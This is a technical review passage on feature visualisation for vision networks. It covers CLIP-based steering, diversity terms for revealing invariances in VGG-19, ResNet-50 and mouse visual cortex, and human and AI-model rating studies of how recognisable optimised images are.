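The gradient ∇f has one entry per lower neuron, which shows how much the unit's activation would change if that neuron's activation increased. Multiplying ∇f by g(x) estimates how much each lower neuron contributes to the unit's activation. The second term therefore rewards the theme only through lower neurons that also affect the unit's activation.

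For example, suppose the theme is faces and two lower neurons, both typical of faces, have probe weights of 0.5 and 1. Their current activations are 2 and 3, but the unit depends only on the first, with ∇f = (1, 0). The second term is 0.5 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 × 0 = 1. Without the gradient, the simpler term w · g(x) would be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, and three quarters of it would come from a neuron with no effect on the unit. Goh and colleagues report that including the gradient produces much better images, and say this is probably because it filters out such neurons.

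Steering suits CLIP because some of its neurons respond to very different forms of the same subject. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. Steering toward text and toward faces can show the word and the character in separate images. But the researcher chooses the theme, so an image steered toward faces may contain a face even if the neuron barely responds to faces. Researchers can check whether the neuron responds to the theme by measuring its activation on the finished image or, preferably, on photographs of the theme.

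Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, use class names in place of themes. They look at a neuron in the layer just before the class scores and choose the classes for which the neuron has the largest weights. For each class c, they maximise

(C + ε) (a + γS_c)

Here a is the neuron's activation, S_c is the class score, and C is CLIP's measure of how well the picture matches the class name. The small constant ε limits CLIP's influence, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the class. Finally, the method hides the regions of the picture where the neuron is not very active.

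This can separate a neuron's facets. For one neuron of a ResNet-18, the images for "suspension bridge" and "fireboat" contain long diagonal lines, those for "manhole cover" and "saltshaker" contain round holes, and those for "Maltese" and "orangutan" contain animal faces. The neuron looks polysemantic, and a single optimised image would have to combine all three facets or leave some out.

When γ is small, the images for different classes look much alike. As γ increases, each image becomes more typical of its class, but the neuron's activation falls. A two-pixel example without CLIP shows why. The neuron responds only to the first pixel (a = x₁), the class score depends only on the second (S_c = x₂), and the length of the image is fixed at 1.

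| γ | Best image | Neuron's activation | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In ResNet-18, the two goals overlap because the chosen classes depend strongly on the neuron. After 400 steps, the generated images produced an average activation of 32.9, compared with 25.2 for the three photographs that activated each neuron most strongly.

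Still, the class score, when γ is large, and CLIP can both add things to the picture that have little to do with the neuron. For a class whose name includes "trumpet, trump", CLIP could add Donald Trump's face next to the instrument. For a network trained on Lego bricks, which are unlike the images CLIP handles well, the pictures were often unreadable.

Ju and colleagues also asked 20 members of the public and eight computer-vision practitioners which of three images was easiest to understand. The public chose the full method 42.7 per cent of the time, the version without CLIP 39.9 per cent and ordinary activation maximisation 17.4 per cent. Practitioners chose the full method 80 per cent of the time. Because the question named the class, people may have preferred the picture that looked most like that class, so the survey is poor evidence that the images show what the neuron responds to.

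### Facets that these methods miss

Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters by hand and left open the true number of facets. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise existing methods for polysemantic units because they still rely on a fixed number.

Clustering can't determine how many clusters to use. Suppose four photographs lie at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line. The sum of squared distances to the nearest centre is 65 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. Two clusters look right because the drop from 65 to 1 is so large. The photographs of a real class rarely form such clear groups, and the sum keeps falling as clusters are added. Using too few clusters merges different facets, while using too many splits one facet into near-duplicates. Nguyen and colleagues note that even their largest cluster may be large only because k-means could not divide it further.

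Choosing only the photographs with the highest activations hides other facets. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network, and that images producing lower activations are often very different. For one ResNet-18 neuron, Ju and colleagues found no sign of spiders in the photographs that activated it most, but spiders did appear in the class-conditional images.

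A facet that is missing from the photographs can't form a cluster. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that using data separates facets more naturally but may reveal less about how the network behaves on other images. Steering has a similar limit, because it finds only the themes or classes on the researcher's list.

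## Diversity terms: making the images in a set differ

A diversity term is a part of the objective that rewards the images in a set for differing from one another, so gradient ascent optimizes for variety as well as a strong response. It doesn't require photographs, as clustering does, or a list of themes or classes, as steering does. Repeated runs from random noise are no substitute for this term, even for a unit as simple as the complex cell, which responds to stripes of one orientation in any position.

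### Why separate runs miss the complex cell's invariance

The standard mathematical version of a complex cell, the energy model, has two filters, g₁ and g₂. Each is a patch of stripes that fades out towards the edges. The stripes have the same orientation and width in both filters, but those in g₂ lie a quarter of a cycle further along. The cell adds the squares of the two filter responses:

a(x) = (g₁ · x)² + (g₂ · x)²

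The phase φ is the position of the stripes in an image, with 360° for a full cycle. If the image and both filters have length 1, the dot products are cos φ and sin φ, and the activation is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 at every phase. Each run of activation maximisation can end at any phase, so a handful of runs would reveal the invariance.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a different mechanism, in which a complex cell combines several simple cells that each respond to stripes in only one position. Unless the simple cells match perfectly, one phase produces a slightly stronger response than the rest. Suppose that

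a(φ) = 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ

The activation never falls below 0.8, so the unit still responds to stripes in any position. But the activation has a single peak at φ = 0, and gradient ascent reaches that peak from every phase except exactly 180°. A viewer would see the same stripes in the same place after every run and mistake the unit for a simple cell.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated a complex cell of this imperfect kind and optimised six images, each starting from different noise. Four of the six ended up as the same image, which had the highest activation.

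Researchers still rely on restarts. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain activity, using five random starts for each of seven brain regions. For a region associated with places, the images consistently show straight lines. Images for an imperfect complex cell would also agree with each other, so the region may respond to other patterns too.

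### Comparing textures with Gram matrices

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* comes from style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. It compares images by their Gram matrices. If A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p in some layer, the entry for channels k and l is

G_kl = Σ_p A_k(p) A_l(p)

The entry is large when the two channels are strongly active in the same places. Summing over positions discards where those places are, so the matrix describes the texture of an image rather than its layout.

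To compare images x_i and x_j, the method writes each Gram matrix as one long vector, vec(G), and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity term is the negative sum over all pairs of images:

C = − Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} vec(G_i) · vec(G_j) / ( ‖vec(G_i)‖ ‖vec(G_j)‖ )

The search changes all the images together to maximise

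Σ_i a(x_i) + λC

where the diversity weight λ sets how much variety counts relative to activation. The image priors described earlier still apply.

For one GoogLeNet channel, the single optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests that the channel responds to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards. All of them have a furry texture, so *Feature Visualization* concludes that the channel responds mainly to fur. The dataset examples broadly support this and include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

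### Rewarding the smallest distance

Cadena and colleagues also optimise a set of n images together, but their objective is

L = Σ_i a(x_i) + α Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j)

The first sum is the total activation. In the second, P(x_i) is the probability of the image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so it gives an explicit probability for a whole image. The researchers set the prior weight α to 0.0005 after looking at the results of a trial run.

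The third part is the diversity term. The distance d(x_i, x_j) is the straight-line distance between the two images' activations in the convolutional layer just before the unit's own layer:

d(x_i, x_j) = ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖

Here h(x) lists the activations of every channel at every position in that layer. Only the closest pair of images counts, so the search moves that pair apart until another pair becomes the closest. The images have a fixed length, half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size, which prevents the search from increasing the distance by raising the contrast.

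Their unit is a neuron at one position rather than a whole channel. This matters for studying position invariance, because maximising a channel would fill the image with stripes whether or not each neuron tolerates a shift. One neuron responds to a circular pattern in one corner of its receptive field, but maximising the average over positions produced an image filled with slanted edges, without the circle.

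### What each term counts as a difference

The table shows an example layer with two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. Each pair of numbers gives the fur and eye activations at one position. The last two columns compare each image with the one that has fur on the left and an eye on the right.

| Image | Left | Right | Gram similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
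| Fur left, eye right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Eye left, fur right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Fur on both sides | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Eyes on both sides | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Swapping the fur and the eye leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. Both images have a 1 for fur with fur, a 1 for eye with eye and a 0 for fur with eye. The Gram term therefore counts them as duplicates, although the swapped image is at a distance of 2 from the original, further than any other image in the table. Replacing the eye with more fur changes the Gram matrix but produces a smaller distance.

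The choice of diversity term should depend on the invariance a researcher is looking for. The Gram term suits a search for different textures or objects, but it gives little reward for sliding stripes sideways, the change that distinguishes a complex cell from a simple one. The distance term rewards that change, but a set of images could also satisfy it by showing one object in several places.

### Smallest distance or average distance?

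Cadena and colleagues say it is important to use the smallest distance between any two images in a set rather than the average. Six striped images can test this for a perfect complex cell, which responds equally to every phase of the stripes. The phases lie on a circle, and the table compares two ways of arranging the six images on it, using straight-line distances for a circle of radius 1.

| Arrangement | Average angle per pair | Average straight-line distance | Smallest angle |
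|---|---|---|---|
| Three images at 0°, three at 180° | 108° | 1.20 | 0° |
| One image every 60° | 108° | 1.49 | 60° |

In the first arrangement, nine of the 15 pairs are 180° apart and six are 0° apart, which gives an average of 108°. With even spacing, six pairs are 60° apart, six are 120° apart and three are 180° apart, which also gives 108°. The average angle therefore cannot distinguish a set that covers every phase from one that contains only two different pictures, but the smallest angle can, because it is 60° in the evenly spaced set and 0° in the other.

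The paper claims more than this tie supports. It says that two opposite clusters maximize the average distance, at 90°, and that even spacing has a smaller average when there are more than four images. The 90° figure is correct if each image is also paired with itself, at 0°, but even spacing then averages 90° too. In straight-line distance, which is what the paper's "L₂ distance" means, even spacing has the larger average. The error doesn't affect the recommendation, because a tie is enough to make the average unreliable.

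The Gram term adds up similarity over all pairs of images, so it can penalise a duplicate less than a new image. Suppose a set has one image with fur on both sides and one with eyes on both sides, and we add a third. If the third has fur on one side and eyes on the other, its similarity to each of the others is 0.71, and the three pairs add up to 1.41. If it is a copy of the image with fur on both sides, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. Real layers have hundreds of channels, so it is easier for a few images to all differ from one another, but the term doesn't guarantee that they will.

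### Choosing how much diversity to ask for

The images stay alike if λ is too small and stop activating the unit if it is too large. Cadena and colleagues try eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and for each unit keep the largest λ at which the average activation of the set stays above 90 per cent of its maximum.

A calculation with two striped images shows what this rule measures. It compares the imperfect complex cell, whose activation is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, with a unit that has a single linear filter and an activation of cos φ. For each unit, the two images have the phases that maximise the sum of both activations plus λ times the angle between the phases, in radians.

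| λ | Complex cell: angle | Complex cell: average activation | Single filter: angle | Single filter: average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 60° | 0.99 | 6° | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 180° | 0.90 | 11° | 0.99 |
| 0.43 | 180° | 0.90 | 51° | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 180° | 0.90 | 106° | 0.60 |

With both units at 90 per cent of their maximum activation, the complex cell's images are 180° apart and the single filter's are only 51° apart. The distance possible between a unit's images for a fixed drop in activation is thus a measure of its invariance, and Cadena and colleagues use it as one. Even a unit with no real invariance can have images some distance apart, so the distance is hard to interpret without a comparison.

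The calculation only allows striped images, but in an actual search nothing keeps the images striped once λ is too large. In the simulated complex cell, the six phases were evenly spaced at λ = 2, but higher values produced images to which the cell responded poorly. The researchers used a threshold of 80 per cent for that cell because they knew its response to stripes stayed above that level. Nobody knows the corresponding level for real networks, so the researchers chose 90 per cent by inspecting the images.

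The rule also applies only to the average activation, so one image can fall well short. For example, five images at full activation and one at 40 per cent average exactly 90 per cent. Readers should therefore check each image's activation separately.

### Invariances in VGG-19 and ResNet-50

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to early and middle layers of VGG-19, a convnet trained on ImageNet. In one layer with 256 channels, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold for every unit, and up to 100-fold for some, while the average activation stayed above 90 per cent. Random starts had therefore missed much of the variety in these earlier layers as well as in the last layers, where researchers had mostly looked for it.

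Hundredfold increases are probably rare, because the histogram that Cadena and colleagues published for these increases has axis labels only up to 25. A larger increase also doesn't necessarily mean a more varied set, since the ratio depends on how similar the images were without the term. A distance that rises from 0.1 to 10 grows 100-fold, while one that rises from 5 to 10 only doubles, but both sets end up equally varied.

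As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a VGG-19 with random weights. The diversity term added much less variety to the images for its units, which suggests that VGG-19 learns its invariances in training rather than getting them automatically from its architecture. This comparison also uses distances relative to those without the diversity term. If the random network's images already differed more without the term, the control would exaggerate the difference between the two networks.

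The sets fell along a range between two types. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, with the grid lines in any position and at any angle. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in many colours and sizes but not in other places. Cadena and colleagues call these units texture detectors and shape detectors, and tested the distinction in two ways:

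- They optimised a picture twice as large as the receptive field so that every crop from it would activate the unit. This worked for texture detectors. For shape detectors, the crops produced a much weaker response than the original set, because the shape has to be in the right place.
- They averaged the images in a set two at a time, which gives 15 blends for six images. The blends still activated shape detectors strongly, but activated texture detectors much less, since overlaying two shifted grids destroys both.

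Units that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. A perfect complex cell would do well on both, so the pattern was not inevitable.

ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs, but at 90 per cent activation its early units allowed less variety on average than VGG-19's. Hardly any had crops that resembled the optimised set, while blends of two images usually worked well. Its early layers therefore contain many shape detectors but almost no texture detectors, which the researchers suggest may explain why VGG networks work better than ResNets for style transfer. Ordinary activation maximisation would probably not have revealed this difference, because a single image can look the same for a unit that tolerates shifts and one that doesn't.

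### Unrelated eyes and unnatural blends

A diversity term rewards any difference between images that barely lowers the unit's activation, including differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details, such as eyes, can appear in the images because they make one image unlike the others. An eye in an empty corner changes the Gram matrix, and if the unit doesn't respond to the eye, adding it doesn't lower the activation.

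This makes missing details better evidence than added ones. In the dog fur example, if an image without eyes still activates the channel strongly, the channel doesn't need eyes. To show that the eyes in an image contribute to the activation, one would have to cover them and find that the activation falls.

The images can also differ in unnatural ways. For the GoogLeNet channel that responds to balls, the set shows several types of ball, but footballs aren't cleanly separated from golf balls or tennis balls. The diversity term only requires the images to differ, and images of different blends meet that requirement. *Feature Visualization* reports that little was known about the advantages of different diversity terms.

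Nguyen and colleagues describe an alternative in their survey, which is to maximise two units together. Maximising "bird" with "apron", and then "bird" with "candles", produces two quite different pictures of birds. This makes it easier to tell where the added content comes from, because the researcher chose the apron and the candles, but it only produces combinations the researcher thought of.

The number of images is also a problem, as the number of clusters is for facets. If a unit responds to ten kinds of image, a set of six cannot show them all. If it responds to only one kind, the diversity term still pushes the six images to differ, and the differences may be artefacts. A low distance at the chosen λ would alert the researcher to this, but viewers who see only the images don't have that information.

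### Testing the sets on living neurons

Cadena and colleagues also applied their method to a network that predicts the responses of neurons in monkey visual cortex. They found simple and complex cells but no other kind of invariance, and concluded that neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, probably have no other major kind. A later study in mice found another kind and tested its images on real neurons.

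In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed each mouse 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained a convnet to predict each neuron's response, then used the convnet to compute the image with the strongest predicted response, x*, and a set of 20 different images. The next day they showed the images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons. The team first called these sets "diverse exciting inputs" and now calls them "varied exciting inputs".

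Each set starts from 20 noisy copies of x*, and the search minimises

L = (1/n) Σ_i max( 0.85 − a(x_i)/a(x*), 0 ) − λ min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j)

An image at 80 per cent of the strongest response contributes 0.05 to the sum, while an image at 90 per cent contributes nothing. Above 85 per cent, activating the neuron more brings no further reward, so the search can focus on making the images differ. The researchers keep the largest λ for which every image stays above 85 per cent, which avoids the weakness of a threshold on the average. They measure the distance between pixels within the receptive field.

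Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the sets produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the single best image. This is statistically significantly lower than the predicted 85 per cent, perhaps because the search partly exploits errors in the model. Still, the neurons responded strongly to images that were not in the model's training data and had been deliberately made to differ from one another.

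Ding and colleagues strengthened this evidence by comparing the set with two kinds of control image: the best image altered in random directions, and natural image patches that resembled it. Every control was closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any image in the set. Even so, the altered images produced only 55 per cent of the set's response and the natural patches 63 per cent. The diversity term had therefore produced particular changes that a neuron tolerates, since a change of the same size in another direction usually reduced the response.

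In many of the sets, one part of the receptive field unexpectedly contained the same pattern in every image, while the other part contained what looked like different crops from one texture. To test this, the researchers built new images with a fixed pattern in the first part and random crops of a texture in the second. These produced 86 per cent of the original set's response. Images made entirely of texture crops, which a texture detector would respond to most strongly, produced only 31 per cent.

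Searching photographs would have been a poor substitute for optimising images. Among 41 million natural image patches, only 0.006 per cent reached 85 per cent of a neuron's strongest predicted response, and only 37 per cent of neurons had more than 20 such patches. These patches resembled the optimised sets but varied less.

For the closed-loop tests, Ding and colleagues mostly chose neurons whose image sets were highly varied, though they report that the results also held for randomly chosen neurons. They also scaled the average distance within each set so that 0 corresponds to an ideal simple cell and 1 to an ideal complex cell, which gives reference points that a raw distance lacks. Mouse neurons covered the whole range, with no clear division into types.

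### Distance from a reference image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, start from an image that strongly activates a unit and search for images that differ from it as much as possible but activate the unit just as strongly. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues had already listed a reward for distance from a reference image. The 2025 method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, lets the researcher choose the layer in which to measure that distance. It also needs no gradient, so it could work on living neurons without a model of them.

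With x* for the reference image and h for the activations in the chosen layer, the method has two goals:

maximise ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖ and minimise |a(x) − a(x*)|

An evolutionary search varies the codes of an image generator and favours images that no other image beats on both activation and diversity. It does not use a weight λ to combine the two goals.

The researchers applied this to 77 class units of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Measuring distance between pixels produced images that differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. Measuring it in a middle layer changed mostly texture and colour, and measuring it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A separate classifier identified which of the three distances had produced an image more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

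The variety in a set depends on the chosen distance measure as well as the unit. If distance is measured in pixels and the images differ only in brightness, this doesn't show that the unit is sensitive to viewpoint. In the mouse study, however, measuring distance by the responses of many neurons instead of pixels produced similar sets, probably because neurons at such an early stage tolerate fewer kinds of change than a class unit does.

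With pixel distance, the activation fell by 34 per cent on average. This is well beyond the 10 per cent that Cadena and colleagues allowed, though Tausani and colleagues call the drop minor, and a looser limit permits more variety. Distance from a reference also doesn't force the images to differ from one another. For a complex cell with a reference at 0°, every run could end at 180°. Separate runs of Stretch-and-Squeeze still gave varied images.

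### Learning a continuous family of images

A finite set of images leaves gaps in a continuous range. If a unit responds to an object from every viewing angle, six images show only six angles, and blending two of the images may not produce a valid angle in between. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to generate a continuous family of images. They build on an approach that Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues introduced in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*.

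The small network takes a pixel's coordinates and a number z between 0° and 360°, and returns the pixel's brightness. Each value of z gives a whole image. For a complex cell, z can come to represent the phase of the stripes, so that changing z from 0° to 360° slides the stripes through one cycle.

Training maximises the average, over many values of z, of

a(x_i)/a(x*) + λ log( N_i / F_i )

Here N_i is the average of exp(s/τ) over images whose z is near that of x_i, and F_i is the same average over images whose z is far away. The similarity s is the cosine similarity between two images' pixels, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly s affects the averages. With one near image at s = 0.9, one far image at s = 0.1, and τ = 0.3, the diversity term is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.3 = 2.67. If the network produced the same image for every z, both similarities would be 1 and the term would be 0.

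This term penalises similarity only between images with distant values of z and rewards it between neighbours, so the images change smoothly along the family. Bashiri and colleagues also shifted, rotated and rescaled whole families to see how strongly they activate other neurons. In a model of macaque visual cortex, this sorted neurons into groups that included simple and complex cells. The comparison also shows which of two neurons has the broader invariance. For example, a simple cell's image activates a complex cell after alignment, but the complex cell's full family does not activate the simple cell equally.

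A smooth family of images works well for an invariance such as phase or viewing angle, but less well for unrelated facets. If a unit responds to cat faces and car bodies but to nothing in between, a continuous path between them must pass through images that barely activate the unit, which the activation part of the objective discourages. The search may then produce only cats, whereas a set of separate images could include both.

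## Ratings and naming: do people recognise what the images show?

Even a varied set of images is of little use if viewers can't tell what the images show. Recognisability is how readily people can say what an optimised image shows. It depends on the picture and the viewer, not on the unit, so an ordinary photograph of an espresso is easy to recognise whether or not it activates the unit under study. Researchers measure recognisability by asking people, and the results depend heavily on which question they ask.

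### Scoring against a word, scoring against photographs, and naming

In the easiest task, the viewer sees an optimised image next to a given word, such as "espresso", and rates how well the two match. An inner unit has no class name, so the viewer can instead rate how closely the optimised image resembles real images that strongly activate the unit. The hardest task is naming, where the viewer sees only the optimised image and writes down what it shows.

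Showing people a label biases how they rate an image. Suppose an optimised image contains a brown disc with a pale rim. Someone who has just read "espresso" will probably see a cup of coffee and may give the image 4 out of 5, while someone without the label may write "mushroom" or "drum". The high score shows only that the picture is compatible with the word. A researcher studying an unknown unit has to come up with the word from the picture alone, which is much harder.

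Captions affect readers of papers in the same way. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the images for two units as heart-shaped and wing-like, but warns that these descriptions were added afterwards to guide the reader and are not established facts about the units.

Real images don't reveal the word, but a viewer can match colours and textures without knowing what the images have in common. Naming avoids both problems, but marking the responses requires a correct answer, and only class units have one.

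### VITAL's three-part study

Görgün and colleagues used all three tasks to test VITAL, their method for matching a picture's activations to those of real photographs. Fifty-eight volunteers filled in an online questionnaire.

| Part | What participants saw | What they did | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A class name and images of that class from different methods | Scored each image from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) | 10 |
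| 2 | Image crops that strongly activate an inner neuron, and optimised images for it | Scored each optimised image from 1 to 5 | 10 |
| 3 | One optimised image of a class, without its name | Described it in a word or short phrase | 9 |

Part 1 used randomly selected classes. In part 2, MACO was the only comparison method, because DeepInversion can't make images for inner neurons.

In part 3, each participant chose one of three versions of the questionnaire, which were labelled with arbitrary symbols. All three covered the same nine classes, but each used a different method's image for a given class. For "espresso", one version used VITAL's image, another DeepInversion's and the third MACO's. Nobody saw the same class twice in this part, so a clear image from one method couldn't reveal the answer for another. If the participants split evenly, about 19 people described each image.

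The researchers scored each participant's description by its similarity to the hidden class name. They measured similarity with a sentence encoder, a network that turns phrases into vectors so that phrases with similar meanings are close together.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In parts 1 and 2, Görgün and colleagues report that it received "an order of magnitude" more scores of 4 or 5 than the other methods, though they show these scores in charts, without averages. In part 3, VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. About 95 per cent of the descriptions scored above roughly 0.5 for VITAL's images and above roughly 0.25 for those of the other two methods. VITAL's advantage was especially clear for "hamburger", "grand piano" and some animals.

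Part 3 is the best evidence that VITAL's class images are recognisable, since participants had no label. But a similarity score doesn't measure how many people named the class correctly. Someone who writes "dog" for a Maltese dog should get partial credit, and someone who writes "cat" may get some too, because the two words have related meanings. A count of correct answers would be easier to interpret.

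The result of part 2 is weaker evidence because the task favours VITAL. For an inner neuron, VITAL builds its image from the activations of the patches that activate the neuron most, and participants scored the image's resemblance to patches of this kind. A copy of one of those patches would presumably have scored 5. Each score also combines two judgements, because participants were asked to consider both the resemblance and how interpretable the image was.

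Before part 3, participants had seen ten class images with their names, so they had some idea of what to expect. This probably made naming easier for every method and had less effect on the differences between methods.

Of the participants who gave their details, 61.4 per cent identified as male, 35.1 per cent as female and 3.5 per cent as "other". Most (71.9 per cent) were aged 25 to 34, with 17.5 per cent aged 18 to 24 and 10.5 per cent aged 35 to 44. The optional questions covered only age and gender, so the study can't show whether people who work with neural networks gave different answers. Experience may matter, since computer-vision practitioners in the survey by Ju and colleagues described earlier chose the full method almost twice as often as the public did.

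Görgün and colleagues report that people still struggled to recognise VITAL's image of a vacuum cleaner, and that its images of scorpions and water snakes for one vision transformer didn't clearly show the animals.

### Rating inner units that have no name

For an inner unit, researchers can ask whether different people see the same thing in its images, even though nobody knows the correct answer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this test on 100 features of a DINOv3 encoder to compare EnergyDPS, which samples images from a diffusion model, with MACO and DiffExplainer.

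For each feature and method, raters saw four images in a two-by-two grid, without the name of the method or the number of the feature. They wrote a short description of what the four images had in common and scored how clearly the images showed it:

- 1: no visible shared concept, or images too unclear to tell
- 2: a weak or vague hint of one
- 3: a reasonably visible concept
- 4: a very clear concept

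Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated the sets of images. The human scores averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. On this scale, EnergyDPS's sets typically showed a reasonably visible concept, while the other methods' sets typically showed only a vague one. The appendix gives each rater's average.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
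|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The reported human averages match the ratings of only the first three people. Including the fourth person's ratings gives averages of 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS is still well ahead, but MACO moves from last place to second.

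All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, which is good evidence that its sets were clearer. The size of its lead over MACO is much less certain. Person 3 scored EnergyDPS 2.55 points higher than MACO, while the other three people scored it 0.13 to 0.42 points higher. Person 3 gave MACO's grids an average of 1.02 over 100 features, which means they saw no shared concept in almost any of them, yet person 1 gave the same grids an average of 2.77. Without person 3, EnergyDPS's lead over MACO drops from 0.86 to 0.30, whereas its lead over DiffExplainer stays at about one point. Four people are too few to tell whose view of MACO is typical.

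### Did the raters see the same thing?

The study measures agreement by comparing the descriptions. CLIP's text encoder turns rater r's description into a vector t_r, and the rater's score w_r serves as its weight. In its standard form, the weighted variance is

V = Σ_r w_r ‖t_r − t̄‖² / Σ_r w_r

where t̄ is the weighted average of the vectors. A low value means that the descriptions are similar.

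For example, suppose each description's vector is a single number. Two raters see a clear concept, give a score of 4 and write descriptions with vectors of 0. A third sees nothing clear, gives a score of 1 and writes a description with a vector of 1. The weighted variance is 0.10, whereas equal weights would give 0.22, because the third rater's guess counts for less.

The variance was 0.251 for EnergyDPS, 5 per cent lower than DiffExplainer's 0.264 and 14 per cent lower than MACO's 0.292. The size of these differences is hard to judge without a reference value, such as the variance among descriptions of unrelated features. Raters can also agree because their descriptions are vague. If they all write "a repeated pattern", the variance is low even though the descriptions convey little about the feature.

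Asking for one shared concept also penalises sets with several facets. For the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cat faces and car bodies, two clear pictures of cats and two of cars would be an informative set, but a rater who follows the instructions would have to give it a 1 or a 2. Four pictures of cats would score higher, despite leaving out the cars. These scores can show that a set is coherent, but they are a poor measure of how well it covers a unit's facets.

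### AI models as raters

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite rated the same grids on the same scale as the human raters. Their scores for EnergyDPS, 2.90 and 3.09, are close to the human average of 2.88. GPT-5.4 ranked DiffExplainer second by a small margin, while Gemini-3-flash-lite ranked MACO second by a clear margin. The human raters also disagreed about second place.

AI raters could therefore be a cheap way to compare which methods give the clearest images. The case for using them to judge individual units is weaker, because the published scores are averages over 100 features, and an AI model could match the human average while rating quite different features as clear.

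The CLIP scores in the VITAL paper are another substitute for human judgement. CLIP chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which is easier than naming an image freely but harder than judging whether one given name fits. The correct name was among CLIP's first five choices for 92.6 per cent of VITAL's ResNet50 images, compared with 29.7 per cent of MACO's.

However, CLIP and people can disagree. CLIP's accuracy on MACO's ResNet50 images fell from 12.9 per cent at 224 pixels across to 1.6 per cent at 1,024, yet Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read. This is one example based on their own impression, not a measured difference between CLIP and people.

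In another experiment, the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to VITAL's references. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, although ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. The network and its class units had not changed, so a low recognisability score can be due to the reference photographs and doesn't by itself mean that the unit is hard to interpret.

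### Yes, maybe or no

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* addresses a simpler question, whether a unit is interpretable. The researchers sampled 640 displays per layer of a vision transformer, some for individual neurons and some for sparse autoencoder features. They rated each display "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a brief explanation, without knowing which kind of unit it showed. Because their experience might bias them, they also ran a study with 16 non-experts.

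Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle layers, where some features responded to things that are hard to describe, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

These displays showed the photographs, patches and classes from the dataset with the strongest activations, not optimised images. The results therefore concern which units people can interpret from real images, and can't be compared with the scores for VITAL or EnergyDPS.

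Whether people can interpret a feature depends partly on how it is displayed. Many features in the early layers seemed uninterpretable until the researchers looked at the most active patches instead of whole photographs. One such feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, which a viewer could easily miss in whole photographs.

A "yes" also means only that the viewer found an explanation. Two people could answer "yes" with different explanations in mind, which is why the written explanations are useful. Even if the explanations agree, someone would have to test them on new images to see whether they are correct.

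### The strongest response is not always the clearest picture

Researchers who run activation maximisation several times have to decide which images to show. The image with the highest activation may not be the easiest to recognise.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* gives an example from a model that predicts brain activity. The unit is the average predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Five runs from different random starts all produced images with facial features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The researchers made this judgement themselves, without independent raters.

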